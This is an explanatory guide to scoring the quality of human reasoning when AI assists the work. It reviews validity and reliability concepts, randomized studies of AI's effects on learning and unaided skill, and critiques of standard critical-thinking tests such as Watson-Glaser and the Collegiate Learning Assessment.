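# How to score the quality of human reasoning in AI-assisted work

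## What it means to score reasoning

Scoring reasoning means assigning a grade, number or rank to how well a person's stated reasons and evidence support their stated conclusion. Teachers do it when they mark essays, and intelligence agencies do it when they review analysts' reports. The scorer usually sees only the finished text, which is a greater limitation now that an AI system may have written part of it.

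Suppose two analysts at a trade ministry are asked whether a neighbouring country will restrict its grain exports before winter. They have the same sources and one afternoon to work. One works alone and the other uses an AI chatbot. Their manager reads both memos, finds the AI-assisted one clearer and more thorough, and gives it 5 out of 6 and the other 4.

### Product, process and person

That 5 could be a rating of the product, which is the memo itself. It could be a rating of the process: what the analyst read, which explanations she considered and dropped, and whether she checked what the chatbot told her. Or it could be a rating of the person, meaning how well she would handle a new question next week without AI. The manager saw only the memo, so any judgment about the process or the person is an inference. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, drew a similar distinction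 for student portfolios, which teachers use to judge both the work inside and the student's knowledge and skills.

For a long time, a good text was reasonable evidence of its writer's ability, because it took some ability to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this kind of evidence on an online job platform. Before the platform introduced AI, employers paid more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, because tailored proposals predicted who could complete the work (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Now anyone can generate a tailored proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about theoretical papers, whose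 text used to be some evidence of the thinking behind it.

Experiments show that the quality of the product, the process and the person can differ, and not always in the same direction. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. The AI group's essays were hardly better, but on a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, that group scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A grader who saw only the essays would have missed this gain. Students who mostly had the AI do the work showed the reverse pattern. Their essays improved while they had AI, but the improvement was gone a week later when they wrote without it.

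The process can also change while the quality of the finished work stays about the same. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a chatbot that questions students about their arguments but writes no essay text. A class study of 65 secondary-school students compared it with an ordinary chatbot on the same language model. MAIKE's users engaged more in dialogue about ideas (56% against 44%), but the two groups' essay scores differed little. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the essays.

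The closest real counterpart to the two memos is a trial with about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026). The students had 75 minutes to write a memo of about 750 words summarising the law from a 12-page packet of sources. Those who used AI produced work that was 50% to 70% better. They then also did better on a legal analysis without AI. In the comments under Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one of the researchers wrote that the team had predicted the opposite, and that the AI seems to have helped students understand the sources.

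So the students' work and their own abilities both appear to have improved. But Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes the unaided tasks as questions about the same legal materials and a memo applying them to a set of facts. A student who understood those materials better would do well on both tasks without becoming better at legal reasoning in general.

### Reasoning, right answers and good writing

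Scoring the *quality of reasoning* requires a more precise standard than the manager's impression. In *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence organisations*, a research group at the University of Melbourne defines an analysis as well reasoned if the arguments it sets out establish the conclusion it states. Taken literally, this is strict, since most real memos can only make a conclusion more likely.

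The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, uses a broader definition. In its *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI* (2021), IARPA asked researchers how to measure reasoning in reports on real political, military and economic questions. It defines a good report as one that addresses all the key evidence on both sides, evaluates that evidence properly, and draws accurate inferences from it.

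The two definitions can lead to different scores when a memo omits a relevant fact. Suppose the grain memo argues carefully from harvest figures but doesn't mention that a farmers' party has just won the neighbour's election. The argument may look complete, and only a reader who knows about the election can mark the memo down for the omission. Anyone scoring by IARPA's definition therefore needs to know the subject as well as the rules of argument.

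Under the Melbourne definition, good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose an analyst concludes that trade restrictions are unlikely because the harvest is a record, the silos are full and the trade minister has promised open borders. If a flood then ruins the stores and the border closes, she was wrong but still reasoned well, while a colleague who correctly predicted the closure because he disliked the minister reasoned badly. IARPA also wanted measures that work when nobody knows the truth and perhaps nobody ever will, so a scorer cannot simply check the answer. Over many questions, though, better reasoning should produce more right answers, since there would be little point in measuring it if it never did.

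Good writing is harder to separate from good reasoning. IARPA asked researchers, "How does the method distinguish quality of reasoning from quality of writing?" The two overlap, because a vague sentence can hide which claim supports which. The rubric of the Collegiate Learning Assessment, a test for university students, scores analytic reasoning, writing effectiveness and writing mechanics separately. Mechanics (grammar, spelling, punctuation) are easy to separate from reasoning, but "writing effectiveness" includes building logically cohesive arguments and explaining how evidence bears on the problem, which are both part of reasoning. Favero and colleagues use a different division, taken from earlier research on argument quality. Logical quality covers the relevance and sufficiency of reasons, rhetorical quality covers clarity and persuasive presentation, and dialectical quality covers fair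 engagement with other positions.

When people wrote without AI, polished writing was at least a rough sign of good work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, using software to estimate which abstracts an AI had helped to write. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked whether each recent paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a crude measure of quality, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

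### Consistency, cause and size

A score has to be reasonably stable before anyone can interpret it. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the rater, the occasion or the set of questions changes. If a second manager reads the grain memo and gives it a 3, or the first manager rereads it on Friday and gives it a 4, the original 5 carries little information.

Unreliable scores also create false patterns. At the end of the law-student trial, everyone revised a memo with AI, and Minnesota Law reports that weak drafts often improved while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers think AI sometimes took the place of careful thinking, and they may be right. But some drafts score high partly through luck, such as a generous grader or a fortunate choice of points, and luck tends not to repeat. High scores would therefore tend to fall on a second marking,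 and low scores would tend to rise, even if the AI had no effect. The trial had no group revising without AI, so we can't tell how much of the pattern came from this drift.

A comparison group helps most when people are assigned to it at random. *Random assignment* is meant to make the groups alike, on average, in everything except the thing under study. Contractor and Reyes ran two computer labs side by side in each of eight time slots and randomly chose which lab could use AI. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI, and perhaps those with weaker results were keener to have help with the prose.

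Even in a randomized trial, only what the researchers assign is random. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned permission to use AI, and about 68% of the students who had permission used it. Those students chose for themselves whether to ask for explanations or for a finished draft. The essay gains faded for students who asked for finished drafts, but this may partly reflect the kind of student who makes that choice.

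Researchers often express the size of a difference, called the *effect size*, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from the average. In the Contractor and Reyes experiment, the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, so the gain of 6.7 points comes to 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size lifts a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The test had only five questions, so the gain equals about a third of a question.

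Expressing gains in standard deviations allows comparison across tests with different scales. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations in 747 randomized trials of educational programmes. A percentage gain like the law students' 50% to 70% is harder to compare across tests because it depends on where the scale starts. For example, a rise from 2 to 3 is a 50% gain, but if the same scale started one point lower, the rise would be from 1 to 2, a 100% gain. Standard deviations depend on the group tested, so the same gain in points looks larger among very similar students, whose scores are less spread out.

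### Measuring the right thing

Counting the words in the two memos would be a perfectly reliable way to score them, since any two clerks would get the same totals on any day. But the totals would measure the length of the memos rather than the quality of their reasoning.

A longer response can score higher even when its reasoning is no better. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) describes an earlier analysis of College Board exams in which length was the main predictor of an essay's score. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites an automated scoring system that raised scores by an average of 0.93, on a scale from 1 to 6, when a second copy of a response was pasted after the first. When Walsh and Ivan tried this on their own newer system, which uses a large language model, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Designers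 can therefore remove this fault, but they have to look for it, because a high reliability figure would not reveal it.

The word count lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after (the "construct") and not something else. A test of scientific knowledge with long, difficult passages has a milder form of the same problem, because it also measures reading ability.

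*Criterion validity* is agreement with an independent standard. For example, a rubric (a list of criteria with described levels) for doctors' written diagnoses has criterion validity if biopsies confirm the diagnoses in high-scoring write-ups more often than those in low-scoring ones. Policy memos rarely have such a standard, but when they contain forecasts, the outcomes can serve as one. Outcomes also allow a check on the analyst's confidence. An analyst is *well calibrated* if, of fifty events she calls 80% likely, about forty happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who lives where it rains on three days in ten can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated while ignoring that day's weather. This is one reason forecasters use fuller measures such as the Brier score.

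Messick names two general threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure leaves out part of the quality being measured. A rubric that counts the sources in a memo partly measures whether the analyst addressed the evidence, but not whether she weighed it properly or drew sound inferences from it. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the score also reflects something other than that quality, such as length or polish. This can lower scores, as when hard reading passages in a science test penalise weak readers who know the science. It can also raise them, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness", when the task contains clues that let people succeed without the ability being measured.

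Help from an AI fits that description well if the score is supposed to be about the person. An analyst whose chatbot supplied the counterarguments gets credit for thinking of them. But if the minister only wants to know whether the memo is sound, their source doesn't matter, and the 5 may be right. In Messick's account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself.

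People can also disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of "mathematical power", the broader ability that American mathematics teachers had adopted as their standard. A ministry whose analysts will always have a chatbot could similarly argue that using one well is part of the job, in which case the manager's 5 may be evidence about the analyst after all.

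## What counts as AI having improved someone's thinking

A claim that AI has improved someone's thinking needs a stated comparison. Suppose a trade ministry gives its analysts a chatbot for three months and then announces that AI has improved their thinking. This might mean that the analysts do better work with the chatbot than without it, that they now do better without it than if they had spent the three months practising on their own, or only that they do better than if they had not practised at all. An experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another.

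### Two quantities

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two quantities based on these comparisons. The paper is about fact-checking online claims, but the quantities can also describe other skills.

The *Tool-Removal Cost* (TRC) is the difference the AI makes at the moment of use, among people who have already practised in some way $c$:

$$\text{TRC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{now}}(c, \text{AI}) - Y^{\text{now}}(c, \text{no AI})\right]$$

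Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people and questions. A TRC of 0.2 means that the share of right answers is 20 percentage points higher with the AI than without it.

The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* (ETE) concerns later work, which everyone does without AI. It compares people who practised in way $c$ with people who did something else, $k$:

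$$\text{ETE}(c,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{\text{later}}(c) - Y^{\text{later}}(k)\right]$$

Trattner's full definitions also specify the length of the delay, how closely the later questions resemble the practised ones, what other resources people may use (such as web search), and any tests they take during the delay. Two studies that differ on any of these measure different things, so their results can conflict without either being wrong.

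Measuring either quantity requires randomly assigning people or questions, because a gap is hard to interpret otherwise. Trattner describes a study of 552 US adults in which people judged four claims with AI and then four more without it, and accuracy in one group fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. But the unaided claims always came last, so tiredness may have enlarged the drop, or practice may have reduced it. The economist Deming (2026) gives a cruder example from Brown University in *The education of an AI skeptic*. Students in a course that banned AI averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The 47-point gap may be strong evidence of cheating, but it is not a TRC, because the two exams were different and many students dropped the course rather than sit the final.

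The word "cost" suggests that people have lost some skill, which TRC doesn't measure. Two definitions from *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) help show why. The *global effect* is how much better people do with an algorithm they have used all along than if they had never had it. The *skilling effect* is how much better or worse people do when they lose the algorithm after long use than if they had never had it. At any given moment, the TRC equals the global effect minus the skilling effect.

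Suppose analysts who have never had a chatbot get 60% of questions right. Long-term users might get 75% right with the chatbot and 55% without it, or 85% with it and 65% without it. The TRC is 20 in both cases, but the users' own skill is 5 points below the 60% baseline in the first case and 5 points above it in the second. Few studies can distinguish these cases. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

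### One set of results, two verdicts

Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which some people practise fact-checking with AI, some practise without it, and some do an unrelated activity. Later, everyone judges new claims without AI. Both groups that practised get 70% right, and the group that didn't gets 60%. The TRC is 20 points.

The ETE is 0 when compared with unaided practice. The AI raised people's accuracy while they had it, but afterwards they were no better than if they had practised without it. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". If the comparison is with no practice at all, the ETE is +10 points, and the same AI counts as having improved people's own ability.

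Both verdicts are correct, and which one matters depends on what people would otherwise have done. A ministry that introduces chatbot sessions should expect a 10-point gain in unaided skill if it had no training before, but no gain if the sessions replace its existing training exercises.

Neither verdict shows whether anyone improved on their own starting point. All three groups got better if everyone began at 50%, but worse if everyone began at 75%. A negative ETE against unaided practice may therefore mean only that AI users learned less than they could have. Showing that they got worse requires a comparable test at the start.

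### New questions, a delay and a margin

The later questions have to be new, because otherwise people can answer from memory. An analyst whose chatbot told her that the neighbour would keep its border open can repeat that answer next week without understanding export policy any better. New questions can also differ more or less from the original. A question about another country's grain exports would be a near test of what she learned, while one about vaccine exports would be a far test, because she would have to check evidence the same way in a different field.

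Testing after a delay separates lasting change from effects that wear off, such as a method still fresh in the mind or irritation at losing the tool. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days as an example, and longer for tools that people will use throughout their working lives. Waiting can change the result in either direction. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the students' gain fell from 7.2 percentage points immediately afterwards to 3.9 a week later (the 7.2 comes from the October 2026 version of the paper; an earlier version had 6.7). Contractor and Reyes also summarise a trial with 69 young novice programmers, in which practice with an AI code generator made no detectable difference to an immediate test. A week later, those who had used it were 0.41 standard deviations ahead, although the evidence for that difference was marginal.

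A third requirement is that the analysis not treat a "not statistically significant" difference as evidence that the groups were equal, as readers often do. The phrase means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. When 474 of Trattner's participants came back after about eight days, those who had practised with an AI that showed evidence before its verdict had 21% lower odds of a right answer than those whose AI gave the verdict first. The difference was not significant, since the p-value was 0.052 and the usual threshold is 0.05. But the plausible range ran from 38% lower odds to practically no difference, so calling the two groups equal would ignore most of that range.

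To show equality, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps 5 percentage points. They then check whether the whole range of plausible differences lies within that margin on either side of zero. Trattner's comparison didn't pass this test either, so it remains unresolved.

### Experiments in which AI users did worse

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI group had a sidebar chatbot that was already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Then the researchers took the chatbot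 away without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Effect size (standard deviations) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

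The AI group solved fewer problems every time. It also skipped more, although in Experiment 2 the difference in skipping could easily be chance.

Experiment 1 probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant could meet that threshold with the chatbot's help. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with. In Experiment 2, they instead based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took unaided, and the effect was less than half as large, at 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a problem out of three.

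The control group spent the session solving problems unaided, so these experiments compare AI use with active practice. They show that unaided practice prepared people better than practice with an AI that gave out answers. They are much weaker evidence that anyone lost a skill. In Experiment 2, people who mainly used the chatbot for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, but the pretest problems took one step and the final ones took three. The control group's scores held steady despite the same increase in difficulty, perhaps because they had practised.

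The timing of the test is a bigger limitation. Participants took it immediately after losing access to the chatbot, and their pay didn't depend on right answers. Someone who has just lost an easy source of answers may not feel like doing fractions, but might the next morning. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

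How people used the chatbot seemed to matter too. In Experiment 2, those who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who reported not using the chatbot solved 89%. The hints may not explain the difference between the first two groups, because people chose how to use the chatbot. The non-users worked through the problems much as the control group did, without AI, but the control group solved only 77%. People who turn down available answers are probably more able or more determined than average, in ways that an easy pretest would miss.

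In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by randomizing how many points participants lost for requesting help. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could request help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct place of one object per request. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no help.

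From the first phase to the last, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help displaced practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI passes only a lenient test (one-sided p < 0.10), which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

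Wu and colleagues also compared people who had asked for help with people who hadn't. In the last phase, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects per minute and those who hadn't placed 3.86. Asking for help may not have caused this difference, because the groups weren't formed at random. Of the 75 people who didn't ask, 33 could have, and people who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask. The same doubt applies to the finding that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement.

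*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), with a version that had guardrails ("GPT Tutor"), or with only their books and notes. Compared with the books-and-notes group, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam that followed, which everyone took unaided, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

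GPT Tutor gave hints and withheld the answers, and its students did about as well in the exam as those without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, estimated the difference at −0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a plausible range from roughly 3 points worse to 2 points better. That range rules out a loss as large as GPT Base's 5.4 points, but not a loss of one or two points.

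A second difference was that the guarded version's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem. When the researchers asked GPT Base for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues doubt that students learned less because GPT Base taught them mistakes, since most of the errors were logical ones and exam scores were not clearly lower on the types of problem where it made more of them. They think students used it as a crutch. Like Liu and colleagues, they compared AI with active practice and tested students in the same session, and each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

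### Gains, and the overall pattern

The Contractor and Reyes experiment comes closer to Trattner's requirements. Its students returned a week later for a second session, though on the same topic. The gap between the groups in that session was 3.9 points, and a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if AI had no effect (p = 0.068). Graders also rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.35 standard deviations higher for their use of evidence and examples, which is closer to reasoning than a multiple-choice score.

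On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules against outside help. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The second session, a week later, also helped with this problem, since neither the supervisors nor the students reported anyone breaking the rules.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of why AI helped here and hurt in the fraction experiments. Students practice fractions by working through the steps, and a ready answer removes that practice. An unfamiliar topic such as carbon capture requires students to take in a lot of information, which a chatbot can explain. More than half of the students who were allowed to use AI asked it to explain something.

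Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized studies that tested students without AI after some had practised with it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. One of the larger gains, 0.26, came from a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, where teachers used an AI tutor in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks. In a programming course in Munich, students with AI did better on the exercise but learned no more than the others.

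Deming's review is broader. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75, most of them randomized trials, and had become more optimistic. He counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative.

A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one. It also covers studies of feedback and writing as well as learning, so some of the positive results may not concern unaided ability. Deming considers whether researchers left unfavourable results unpublished, and argues that this isn't a serious problem. Of the 14 studies whose analysis plans he could confirm were published in advance, 9 were positive, nearly the same share as in the full set. But 14 studies are too few to settle this, because 9 positive results would not be surprising if the true share were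 anywhere from about 35% to 87%. His list would also miss any study whose plan was published but whose results never were.

Deming reads the studies as showing that AI harms learning when it does the thinking, and helps as a tutor or critic for people who have done their own thinking first. The experiments above mostly fit this pattern, though some of the support comes from people who chose how to use the AI. For students' unaided test scores alone, the evidence now favours a modest average gain over an average loss.

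Longer studies of everyday AI use report worse results. Trattner cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimates that AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Neither study assigned AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the results.

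Study time may explain why these findings differ from those of the more favourable experiments. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students with AI used as much of it as the others. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. In the Chinese study, the exam losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same. A fixed-time experiment can show that AI makes an hour of study more productive, but it provides little evidence about students whose study time falls from an hour to twenty minutes when they use AI.

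### If the AI will always be there

One could object that unaided tests are irrelevant if using a chatbot well is part of the analysts' job. Trattner accepts part of this: "A calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic." On this view, a TRC of 20 points is simply a benefit, and the ETE hardly matters.

The objection is sound when the AI is reliably available, when its mistakes are rare, minor or easy to spot, and when people don't need the unaided skill to learn something else. Plenty of work meets these conditions. For example, a clerk who uses AI to format references loses little by forgetting the formatting rules.

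Measuring how well people perform with AI isn't enough if they sometimes have to work without it. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use it less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Medicine may have a similar problem. In a colonoscopy study that Trattner cites, doctors working without AI found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in the meantime, but if using AI weakened the doctors' skills, patients could be worse off when it is unavailable.

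Liu and colleagues add that basic skills are steps towards harder ones, since a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. But an AI can do the algebra too, so this reply holds only if people still need to do or understand something more advanced for themselves.

Checking the AI is one candidate. Bastani and colleagues point out that users cannot easily predict where an AI will fail, and may need the underlying skill to notice when it does. Their example is dated, because GPT-4's errors on school mathematics don't show where current models fail. The argument is stronger for questions like the grain memo, where no answer key exists and a mistaken analysis can look as tidy as a sound one. The quality of the assisted work then depends partly on the analyst's unaided judgment.

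Even a ministry that cares only about assisted work should measure it more than once, because a trial on the first day would miss changes that come with use. Wang and Baiocchi define a *habituation effect* as the difference between how well people perform with an algorithm after long use and how well they perform when they first receive it. The effect can be positive, as people learn when to trust the advice, or negative, as they stop checking it.

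The ministry would also need to know how well the chatbot does alone, which TRC doesn't show. If analysts get 90% of questions right with the chatbot and 70% without it, but the chatbot gets 90% right by itself, the analysts may be adding nothing, and their assisted score is no evidence that they are thinking better.

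## Standard tests of critical thinking

A standard test of critical thinking gives everyone the same kind of questions and the same time limit, with fixed rules for marking the answers. A ministry that wants to know whether its analysts reason better after three months of using a chatbot could buy such a test instead of writing new questions. But the best-known tests are older than chatbots, and their makers wrote them for people working alone.

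Researchers disagree about how to define critical thinking and whether tests can measure it at all (Liu, 2014, *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*). Many definitions include both skills, such as spotting an unstated assumption, and dispositions, such as wanting to hear the other side. The tests below concentrate on skills, which are easier to measure than dispositions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Critical Thinking*).

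### What people have to do

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal dates from the 1930s. *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test* (Possin, 2014) reports that employers around the world use it more than any other test for hiring and promotion. Its long forms have 80 multiple-choice questions and its short forms have 40, divided into five parts. In the first part, inference, people read facts and rate a conclusion as definitely true, probably true, probably false, definitely false or impossible to judge from the data. The other four parts offer two answers per question. People decide whether a statement takes something for granted (recognition of assumptions), whether a conclusion follows necessarily (deduction), whether it follows beyond a reasonable doubt (interpretation), and whether an argument is strong or weak (evaluation of arguments).

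An invented question on assumptions might use the statement "Let's send the wheat by rail, so that it reaches the mills before the frost." The speaker must be assuming that a train can reach the mills before the frost, because the plan makes no sense otherwise, but she isn't necessarily assuming that rail is cheaper than road.

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment describes 25 everyday situations and has open and multiple-choice questions about them. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that people who join community gardens visit the doctor less often, and recommends more gardens to cut health costs. The test-taker writes down what else she would want to know and picks the most useful questions from a list. A good answer would point out that healthy people may be more likely to take up gardening.

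The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. For example, if three bakers ice three cakes in three hours, how long do nine bakers need for nine cakes? The answer is three hours, because each baker ices one cake in that time, but many people think of nine hours.

| Test | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser | 40 or 80 multiple-choice questions on short passages | Answer key |
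| California Critical Thinking Skills Test | Multiple-choice questions on everyday scenarios | Answer key |
| Cornell tests | Multiple-choice questions; Level X for school pupils, Level Z for university students | Answer key |
| LSAT logical reasoning (US law school admission) | Multiple-choice questions on short arguments, such as which fact would weaken one | Answer key |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | A few short problems with tempting wrong answers | Answer key |
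| Halpern | 25 situations with open and multiple-choice questions | Key and human graders |
| Ennis-Weir | An essay in response to a fictional letter | Human graders |
| Collegiate Learning Assessment | Memos and essays, some using a set of documents | Human graders or software |

Most of these tests measure whether a person can recognise good reasoning in someone else's text, and don't examine the reasons she gives for her own conclusions. An analyst who can spot flaws in other people's reasoning may still leave the same flaws in her own memos. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues note in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* that multiple-choice tests are quick and can have good statistical properties, but that researchers doubt how much they reveal about thinking in real situations.

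The Collegiate Learning Assessment comes closer to an analyst's job. In one sample task, a mayor wants to hire more police. Her opponent claims this would only increase crime, and presents a chart showing that counties with more police per resident tend to have more crime. The student has 90 minutes to read a set of documents and write the mayor a memo on the opponent's arguments. A student who accepts the opponent's reading of the chart gets no credit for that point, since high crime may have led those counties to hire more police.

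### How stable the scores are

The multiple-choice tests are scored with an answer key, so graders don't disagree, but a person's score can still vary with the day and the choice of questions. *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal*, a summary by the test's publisher, Pearson, describes the test's reliability on retesting as adequate to excellent. *A protocol for a randomised active-controlled trial* describes the consistency between questions on the Halpern test as generally adequate.

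Scores on the essay tests also depend on who marks the answers. In *A Serious Flaw in the Collegiate Learning Assessment Test*, Possin (2013) cites the test makers' figures, in which two graders' scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and software's scores correlated with a grader's at 0.84 to 0.93. By then, software marked all the answers, and people rechecked a tenth of them.

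Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves a lot of noise in one person's result. Suppose someone takes a test twice and her ability stays the same. If the reliability is $r$, the typical gap between her two scores, in standard deviations, is

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.8$, this comes to 0.63. A rise of half a standard deviation would be impressive as the average result of a course, but a single analyst could easily gain that much by chance. Averages vary much less. With 100 analysts in each of two groups, the groups' average gains would typically differ by only about 0.09 by chance. So a ministry can use such a test to compare two ways of training its staff, but not to find out which staff members have improved.

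Guessing adds to the noise. On the 80-question Watson-Glaser, 64 questions have two options and 16 have five, so someone who guessed every answer would get about 35 right on average. Possin points out that this makes the test less sensitive to improvement.

### Disputed answers

Ennis, in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, advises anyone choosing a test to take it first and check the answer key. In the Watson-Glaser, Possin found a question about a school system with 52 classes of 10 to 40 pupils each. According to the key, it follows that there are at least 550 pupils, but the minimum is 520 (52 classes of 10).

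Other answers in the key are wrong only if the test-taker follows the instructions strictly. In one question, a traveller wants to be sure of avoiding typhoid in South America and decides to get vaccinated before the trip. According to the key, the traveller assumes that typhoid is more common there than at home. Possin agrees that this is likely, but the task is to identify *necessary* assumptions, and this one isn't necessary because the traveller may just not want to be ill on an expensive holiday.

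The instructions also cause problems. In the inference part, people should mark a conclusion as definitely true if it "follows beyond a reasonable doubt". Logicians usually say that a conclusion follows only if it cannot be false when the premises are true, which is a much stricter standard. Someone who has studied logic might apply the stricter standard and lose points, which is why Possin subtitled his paper "The More You Know, the Lower Your Score". But he argues from the wording of the questions and has no data showing that people trained in logic do worse.

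Possin also defends the test against harsher critics. One question concerns Mr Brown, who is in court for the sixth time in a month for keeping his pool hall open too late. Each time he admits it and pays a $500 fine. According to the answer key, it is probably true that staying open late is sometimes to his advantage. Four critics objected that there isn't enough information, since the Mafia might be responsible, or Brown's wife or son. Possin replies that an explanation has to be plausible, not just possible, and that none of theirs explains why Brown admits his guilt so readily.

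The publisher has removed some of the faulty questions, including the one about the 52 classes, from later forms. The philosopher John McPeck raised a more basic objection, that critical thinking is always about some subject, so there is no general skill to test. Possin answers that some forms of argument are valid in any subject, and that learning to weigh experimental evidence in one science helps in others. Both could be partly right, because a general skill may exist and still be of little use to an analyst who knows nothing about grain.

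Possin objects to how graders score the Collegiate Learning Assessment. He criticises in detail an essay that the test's makers had published as an example of high-quality work. The task was to argue for or against the claim that governments should spend on preventing crime rather than on dealing with criminals afterwards. The student argues that no programme could prevent every crime, although nobody had proposed that one could, and treats criminals as either born or made. The essay ends by leaving the decision to lawmakers, courts and voters. Possin concludes that graders reward rhetoric. The high agreement between them doesn't reassure him, because graders can be consistently wrong.

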